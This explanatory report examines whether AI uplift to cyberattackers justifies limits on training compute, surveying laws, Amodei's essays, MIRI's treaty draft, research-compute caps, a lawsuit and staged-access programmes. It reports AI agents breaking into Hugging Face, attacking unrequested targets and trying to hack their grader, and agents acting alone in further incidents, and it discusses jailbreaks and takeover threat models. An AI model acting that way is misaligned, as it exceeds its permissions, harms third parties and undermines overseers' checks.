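# Evidence that AI helps cyberattackers, and what it means for limits on training compute

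## Cyberattacks, uplift and limits on computing power: the basic ideas

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on or disable a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers range from government agencies to lone criminals, and since about 2023 all of them have been able to use general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write and explain code, draft messages in most languages and, increasingly, complete long technical tasks on their own. Over the same period, lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules tied to the computing power used to train these models. If AI helps attackers, the question is whether that justifies limiting the training of more capable models.

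Some people who build AI models want to slow down, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, and he counted misuse for cyberattacks among the risks. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The two statements are compatible, but they support different policies. If good safeguards can prevent misuse, a developer could train the model anyway and guard it well. Others would leave training alone and focus on securing the systems that attackers target.

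The case for limiting training compute because AI helps cyberattackers depends on four conditions, any of which could fail even if the others hold. AI has to give attackers something they would otherwise lack. More capable models have to give them more of it. The amount of computing used to train a model has to be a usable guide to how well the model can hack. And a limit has to keep that ability away from attackers for long enough to justify the burden on everyone else.

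### What a model can contribute at each stage of an attack

Security specialists describe an intrusion as an attack chain, a sequence of stages from finding a target to stealing data or causing damage. The defence company Lockheed Martin drew up a widely used version with seven stages. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and listed examples along this chain. In general terms, the stages and the help a model can give look like this:

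1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks a target and learns about it. A model can summarise public information about an organisation and its staff, and explain publicly reported flaws in the software it runs.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker prepares the tools. A model can help to write or alter code, and can produce props for a deception, such as the profile of a company that does not exist.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the tool or the lure to the victim, often by email. A model can write a fluent and personal message.
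4. Exploitation: the attacker uses a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software, to get in. A model can explain a known flaw. A stronger one can find new flaws and write an exploit, which is a working way to use one.
5. Installation: the attacker makes the foothold last. Here people mostly ask models technical questions about how the victim's kind of system works.
6. Command and control: the attacker steers the compromised machines from a distance. Models supply routine administrative commands and scripts.
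7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, locks or destroys what they came for. A model can pick out the sensitive documents in a very large pile of files.

Much of this is ordinary office work or ordinary programming. A system administrator might make many of the same requests for honest reasons.

How much AI speeds up an attack depends on how much of the attack's time goes on the stages it helps with. Suppose an operation takes 100 days, and the attacker spends 5 of them writing lures and 60 finding a way in. A model that halves the search for a way in saves 30 days, while one that writes the lures instantly saves only 5. Rodriguez and colleagues call the hard stages bottlenecks, and they argue that the main danger from advanced AI is a sharp drop in the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to demand a lot of it. Their example is finding a zero-day (a flaw that the software's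 maker does not yet know about), which can take an expert months.

An agent is a model given tools and a goal that works through many steps with little or no human help. An agent good enough at every stage of a cyberattack could carry out the whole attack. *Tipping the Scales* (September 2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, still treated this as a future possibility and described current AI as mostly a tool for single tasks. It also explained that end-to-end automation would matter to governments because sophisticated attacks have needed months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which makes them hard to time with a military campaign. Automation would remove much of that delay.

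### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than the same attacker would achieve without it. When investigators discover that a gang used a chatbot, they learn that the gang found it useful for something, but not whether the attack would have failed, taken a week longer or gone exactly the same way without it. The gang might have managed with a search engine, ready-made hacking tools or a hired programmer. A high test score doesn't establish uplift either, because a model that solves a difficult hacking exercise gives little uplift to a person who could already solve it just as quickly.

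Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two forms of uplift. Capability uplift means that an attacker can do something previously out of reach. Throughput uplift means that an attacker does familiar things faster, more cheaply or more often. Suppose a gang makes 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and so gets into 10 systems on average. If a model lets it make 10,000 attempts of the same quality, it gets into 100, and the new victims are the same sort of poorly protected organisation as the old ones. That is throughput uplift. If the model instead lets the gang break into a bank that it could never have entered before, that is capability uplift, even though the count may rise only from 10 to 11.

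Whether a model's help counts as throughput uplift or capability uplift depends on who receives it. A model that cuts the search for a zero-day from months to a day gives throughput uplift to an intelligence agency that already employs people who can find zero-days, but capability uplift to a gang that has no such people. We therefore can't say how much uplift a model gives without specifying the attacker.

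Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring uplift by comparing a model's performance with a baseline of people and tools without AI. The measures include how long a task takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise it requires and how easily the attacker can repeat it against other targets. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on their set of 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest, and they concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly added speed and scale. That model is now several generations old, so the finding is better treated as a starting point than as a description of what attackers have today.

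A limit on training compute can affect only future models. It would not reduce any uplift, of either form, that existing models give attackers. The case for a limit therefore depends on how much uplift the next models would add.

### Training compute and inference compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the kind of model that underlies modern chatbots, a standard estimate is:

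training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, roughly short words or parts of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes during training. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. Working out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction takes about 4 more.

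Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 38 followed by 24 zeros. The estimate leaves out some smaller amounts of computation and any further training after the main run. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the calculation counts only those parameters. Leading models have since grown much larger. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts them at about 10^27 FLOP, some 26 times the figure for Llama 3.1.

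Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after training. The model is no longer learning, so only the first 2 of the 6 operations remain, and each token takes about 2 × parameters FLOP. For the large Llama 3.1, that comes to 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. An attacker who had the model read and write 100 million tokens during an operation would use about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a four-hundred-thousandth of the compute Meta used to train it. Proposals to limit AI through computing power usually target training because, although it happens only once, it takes so much compute that few organisations can afford it and the hardware is hard to hide.

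Inference compute also matters. A model often does better when it works on a problem for longer or makes many attempts, and CNAS observed in 2025 that the strongest abilities increasingly depended on spending more on inference. It argued that this trend could favour attackers, because a defender would have to pay to examine all its systems, while an attacker can concentrate the same spending on one promising part.

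### Five kinds of compute-based restriction

People use "compute limits" to mean quite different rules, some of which limit very little. A compute-based restriction is any rule that applies to an AI developer or model because of the amount or kind of computing power involved.

The mildest limit is a threshold that triggers duties. A developer whose training run exceeds a certain number of FLOP has to test the model, report on it or publish a safety plan, and may then continue.

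A licence goes further, because the developer needs permission and the authority can refuse. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains something similar: no large developer may develop, deploy or operate one of the biggest models in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the act asks for the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so this is closer to registering a business than to having a model approved. A draft in the US Senate is closer in substance to a licence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators want to give the federal government the power to stop unsafe models.

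The most literal way to limit training is to cap the compute that anyone may use in any single training run. With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, for instance, Meta would have had to stop training its 405-billion-parameter model after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through.

A cap on the share of compute spent on AI research applies to the whole company rather than to any one model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of a developer that devotes 66 per cent of its computing to making models more capable and would have to cut that to 20 per cent, with 51 per cent going to serving customers. The company would keep its chips and its revenue but do less research. A developer with 10^28 FLOP a year could still train a very large model under a 20 per cent cap, using up to 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a single run.

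This idea became a bill in December 2026, when California Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that, from April 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. It would also make those developers wait before using a new model in their own research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. They describe its aim as slowing AI development as a whole, with no special focus on hacking.

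Finally, export controls limit access to the hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the terms several times. These controls do not limit domestic developers, but they affect both training and inference abroad because the same chips can do both. CNAS's recommendations on AI and cyberattacks include better funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls.

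### The thresholds now in law

The compute thresholds in force or about to take effect in Europe and the United States are the mildest kind of limit. They trigger duties, but developers may still train models of any size.

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. Under the current text, consolidated to 27 July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which places it in the category of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold into this category, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. According to the compliance summary *EU AI Act*, developers of models in this category must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure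 cybersecurity. By the estimate above, Llama 3.1's training compute is almost four times the European threshold.

California set its threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a basic report on it and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2027, a state department will advise each year on whether the definitions still fit the technology.

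New York adopted the same 10^26 threshold and much of the same wording, but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has since passed its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together as legislation about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

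The figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers training models above that threshold to tell the federal government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced it. The Senate draft would override the state laws, and Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan House proposal to bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models.

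The laws also differ in which computing they count. California and New York count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. The European preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also includes the computing used to generate artificial training data. It calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", which leaves open how well compute tracks hacking ability in particular. Developers also set their own danger thresholds, usually based on what a model can do.

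Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level assistance from a model is enough to qualify for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out itself, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, the definition excludes an attack directed by a criminal who uses a model as a skilled assistant, however much damage it does. Both laws also exclude the risk from information that people can find in much the same form without a model, which roughly matches the comparison that defines uplift.

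## The case for limiting the training of capable models

The argument that leads from cyberattacks to a limit on training has five premises. Its supporters have made them in different places, usually while worrying about more than hacking. Put together, they run as follows:

1. Frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time, give attackers large uplift. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that these models "pose very real risks to cybersecurity" and could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.
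2. Hacking skill comes with general ability, so a developer can't leave it out of training. A model that can read a large program and repair a mistake in it can also find that mistake for someone who wants to break in. Amodei expects general ability to keep rising with computing power, and he expects other dangers, beginning with biology, to follow the cyber risk.
3. Safeguards fail and models spread. People can fairly easily word a request so that it gets past a model's refusals, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that American developers are far from being able to stop a foreign state from stealing their models. Chinese companies also use distillation, which means training their own models on the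 outputs of American ones.
4. Defenders need time. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a period in which AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured.
5. Large training runs are visible and people can count them. A run at the frontier needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a developer can estimate its FLOP before it starts.

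Therefore governments should limit large training runs.

The case for limiting training depends on three premises. The first is that developers can't remove the hacking skill from an otherwise capable model. If they could, they could sell the model without that skill, and a limit would be unnecessary. The second is that large training runs leave traces, since otherwise only honest developers would follow a limit. The third is that a delay would give defenders time to catch up, which assumes that attackers' advantage is temporary. If defenders could never catch up, a delay would only postpone the damage.

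Some people who want a sharp slowdown doubt parts of this argument. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. If he is right, the claim that safeguards fail is mainly a prediction about future models.

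Hardly anyone who proposes a limit on training does so because of cyberattacks alone. One way to judge how much cyberattacks matter to a proposal is to ask how much of it would still be justified if hacking by people were the only danger from AI.

### Amodei's three essays of 2026

In June, Amodei did not want to limit training, but he thought transparency laws were no longer enough. Anthropic had until then mostly supported such laws, including the California and New York acts, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. Amodei changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and had proved that AI models now matter to national strategy.

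Amodei therefore proposed rules similar to those for aviation safety. An outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that failed. The threshold would determine only which models were tested. Amodei thought AI might one day need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear material, but he added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

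By September Amodei wanted developers to slow down, for two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he believed had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei stressed that the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

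That is a fear of cyberattacks without a human attacker. The July break-in didn't help any human attacker, because nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face, but it does show that AI agents can break into a real company's systems. To gain as much from such agents, a criminal would have to get hold of equally capable models, make them obey and pay to run them in large numbers.

The September essay also proposes a different use for the extra time. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about how AI goes wrong from the weak models of that time. They can learn a great deal from today's models, and he thought that another year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. In his account, safety researchers at AI companies most need the time, whereas in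 the case based on cyberattacks, it would go to the people who maintain software and run the computers of hospitals and banks.

His September plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. On 30 November he turned to legislation and proposed five principles, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes at length:

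- Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed organisations test frontier models.
- Embedded evaluators: outsiders with roughly the access of an employee check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: a company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones.
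- Pacing the frontier: the government blocks models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

Unlike the June proposal, the last principle could stop a training run. But it is triggered by what a model can do, whereas a compute limit would be based on the size of the run. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, and he names this as one of his disagreements with Amodei.

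Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects great benefits from powerful AI, believes people can build it safely, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause. Under pacing, people choose the speed of development, going faster when security is good and slower when progress threatens to overwhelm their institutions. Leicht also complains that nobody has settled what this would mean in practice.

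Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic will delay the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. He expects the six-week delay to hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

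Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares that pacing to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop instead.

Of the five premises, Amodei's call for a slower pace depends most on the need for time. He doesn't accept that safeguards must fail. If hacking by people were the only danger, his June policy of testing models and blocking unsafe releases would be enough to deal with it, and most of the reason for slowing down would be gone.

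### Capping the compute spent on AI research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, wants a larger slowdown. In August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading developers had signed an open letter about pacing, Lifland and colleagues described four ways for the United States to do it:

- A temporary pause. The government could, for example, make companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
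- Minimum shares. Companies would spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- Older models for research. Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, which would have to stay below a limit such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

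To discourage cheating, the second option would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research. A company that used its safety research compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share what it learned with every competitor. The group regards the ceiling on risk as the best option if governments could run it well, but also the hardest, because it relies on assessors' judgement.

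In November, Dean and Larsen worked out a cap on research compute in detail. A company would log every job that runs on its chips and sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

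Cyberattacks by people play little part in these plans. Lifland and colleagues say they focus on existential risk, which includes human extinction and the permanent loss of control to AI. Hackers matter in the plans mainly because they might steal AI. If American models improve more slowly, foreign companies have less to steal or distil. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China is four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because so much of its progress draws on American work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues separately that the United States has a large enough lead in AI compute to slow down, with about nine times as much as China.

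A cap on research compute would be an odd choice if its only aim were to hinder human attackers. In Dean and Larsen's worked example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Some of those customers are attackers, who could find it easier and cheaper to run existing models. The share for monitoring misuse also rises, from 4 to 11 per cent, but it hardly changes relative to the compute for customers. The benefit to defenders would be that the next generation of models arrives later.

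Lifland and colleagues concede that most of the delay from a constant cap comes while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have it later, when AI is close to surpassing human experts in nearly everything. This drawback might matter less for hacking than for the dangers the cap's designers have in mind, because models become useful to criminals well before that point, and an early delay could help the people who defend computer networks.

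The plan depends most on the premise that outsiders can count compute, and it asks more of them than a simple limit on large training runs would. Auditors have to know each job's purpose as well as its size, and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't precisely define research that makes models more capable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs such accounts of compute use anyway, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

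### An international ban on large training runs

The strictest detailed proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition with the following limits on training:

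| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |

A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the training a developer gives a model after the main run. Chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

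These limits are very low by the standards of present law and practice. The agreement would ban training runs of 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's duties begin at ten times that amount, and Meta used about 38 times that amount to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. Sixteen H100s would take two years to complete one, which makes such a run hard to hide, but they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

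MIRI would ideally limit what models can do. It chose to limit compute instead because people can count the FLOP before training a model, but learn what the model can do only afterward, when it may be too late. It concedes that FLOP are only a rough measure of ability, since better data and algorithms let a smaller run produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 today. The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms for general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

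Scher and colleagues give cyberattacks a minor role. They count large-scale attacks among the risks of advanced AI but think humanity can probably survive them. They write that the main motive for the halt is fear of misalignment and an AI takeover. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement begins with the claim that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. But Scher and colleagues also invite support from people who don't share that fear, because a halt would reduce misuse too.

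If existing models already let attackers do grave damage, the agreement would not prevent it, because people could go on using every model that existed before the agreement, including those trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI allows this because it believes that current models are not yet dangerous in the sense that concerns it. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft seven months before Amodei pointed to Mythos Preview as proof of serious cyber risk. They accept that governments would have to control inference as well as training once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running.

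Scher and colleagues argue for the agreement on the premise that safeguards fail. They treat the failure to stop people from talking models out of their refusals as evidence that developers will not solve the much harder problem of controlling a superintelligence in time. They would consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and had strong controls on misuse.

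### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists self-improving AI and the development of superintelligence among the practices that the groups call unlawful. When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on 13 November, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response.

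Cyberattacks feature more prominently here than in any of the other proposals. Public Citizen, one of the four groups, put bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline of its announcement. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, and alleges that developers went on to investigate thousands of other attacks and losses of control in which their models acted without human intervention. It gives four examples:

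- an attempt to hack the digital library of the University of New Mexico
- unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database
- a false report to the police in Philadelphia
- a way round a paywall that protected vote counts in Georgia

In all four examples, the groups blame AI agents acting on their own, and the false police report is not a cyberattack. Like the July incident, these cases are limited as evidence of what human attackers gain from AI. They support the claim that developers can't control their own models. The opening of the complaint would lose its main examples if hacking by people were the only danger.

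A judge could accept that all of these incidents happened and still decide that the companies should contain their agents better rather than stop work on new ones. The groups' case for a freeze therefore depends on the claim that safeguards fail, and they do allege that the companies can't prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm. They don't need to measure compute, because they are asking for an order against named companies. That order would not bind developers they haven't sued, including any in China.

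## The case for testing models and controlling access instead

Other proposals would let developers train models of any size but control what happens to the finished model. Their rationale is that the same skill is useful to both a company's security staff and a thief. A limit on training would keep the model from both, so these proposals aim to restrict only the thief's access.

Supporters also prefer to regulate an ability that somebody has measured. Once a model exists, testers can measure how well it hacks on a practice network. Amodei adds that laws written before a risk is clear tend to create low-value compliance work and miss the most important dangers. MIRI answers that testing a finished model may come too late. That worry is serious for a model that acts on its own, but less so for hacking by people, because a criminal gains nothing from a finished model without access to it.

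### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer first gives a new model to a small group of vetted users, then admits more people as it gains confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the general public and offered through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

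Anthropic also monitored how the partners used the model. According to the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, automated classifiers would look for signs of misuse but would not block the partners' requests. The protection came mainly from the choice of partners, because defenders looking for flaws make much the same requests as attackers, and blocking those requests would have hindered the defensive work.

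OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is open to many more people. At launch, individuals could join by proving their identity, companies could apply for whole teams, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. Members still had to follow rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission, and automated monitors looked for suspicious activity. In April OpenAI said it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

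Either programme gives defenders a head start. Suppose they get a model 90 days before attackers have anything as good. If a program's maker needs 30 days to repair a flaw and its customers need 45 days to install the repair, they finish with 15 days to spare. A hospital that takes six months to install updates gets no benefit, and it may be worse off, because a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. The head start therefore most helps organisations that already maintain their computers well.

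Choosing the members is also difficult, because a short list leaves out most of the organisations that need protection, while each new member is another place from which access could leak. In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked the government to help developers design the vetting, identity checks and monitoring that would let large numbers of defenders use such models. It also proposed mandatory security standards for outsiders who have access to versions with weaker safeguards.

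Governments may choose different criteria for access. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rule based on nationality excludes Canadian hospitals as well as hostile intelligence agencies. A briefing note from the Royal Australian Air Force raises the concern that inconsistent access controls could cause the United States and its allies to miss the chance to strengthen their defences before adversaries have similar models.

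### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Staged access has so far depended mostly on developers' choices. The release of Mythos Preview made officials more willing to regulate. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after April, most noticeably in the Trump administration, which had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks. On 2 June, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, with tests for severe risks and third-party audits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. Anthropic published its framework about a week after OpenAI's.

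Under the framework, large developers would test their models for the four dangers that Amodei had listed and publish the results. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the most capable models would publish a review of it. Anthropic set out several ways to give a government agency power over unsafe models. In one, the agency could act for any of four reasons:

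- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already on the market. A limit on training would not give the agency that last power.

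On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. They could accept payment from the developers they assess if it didn't depend on the result.

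An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The framework suggested that an agency might have to go through a court, but the first three of its four reasons for acting require no proof of danger. Under the framework, a developer that skipped its evaluation could lose the right to release new models. The draft bill would instead require the department to show that a disaster was close.

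That test works poorly for cyberattacks. Officials may know that a model can find dangerous flaws but not who will use it or when, which makes it hard to call the harm imminent. And if a court counts damage one incident at a time, as the California law does, a model could help 1,000 gangs steal $2 million each, or $2 billion in total, without reaching the damage threshold. Throughput uplift tends to produce this kind of scattered damage. The draft is better suited to a single attack on a power grid or a payment system.

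Safety advocates preferred the FRONTIER Act to the draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced this bipartisan bill in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would create a public register of the largest frontier developers and require them to report incidents within 72 hours, including some that have not yet harmed anyone. According to Stanciuc, the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators and makes models much harder to block. Bullock, of the research group LawAI, warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had itself raised this risk in June and suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

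The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for the text. He said he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document. He called the language on state laws too broad but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. At least in that account, he did not withdraw the test for blocking a model, and that test matters more for cyberattacks than the wording on state laws.

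Congress may soon be more willing to pass such a bill. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and that their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation, although the White House may resist it.

### The AI Threat Prevention Act and the White House Accord

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a stricter proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December. Its summary gives cyberattacks as the first example of what AI systems can enable. The act would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys such systems, and it would ban the most dangerous ones. Developers would have to get a model tested first, whereas Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government to stop a model. The ban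 also goes further than controlling access.

The White House prefers to leave the matter to the companies. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump wants the government to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and risks, including cybersecurity risks, during training and deployment. A second internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee oversees this work and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

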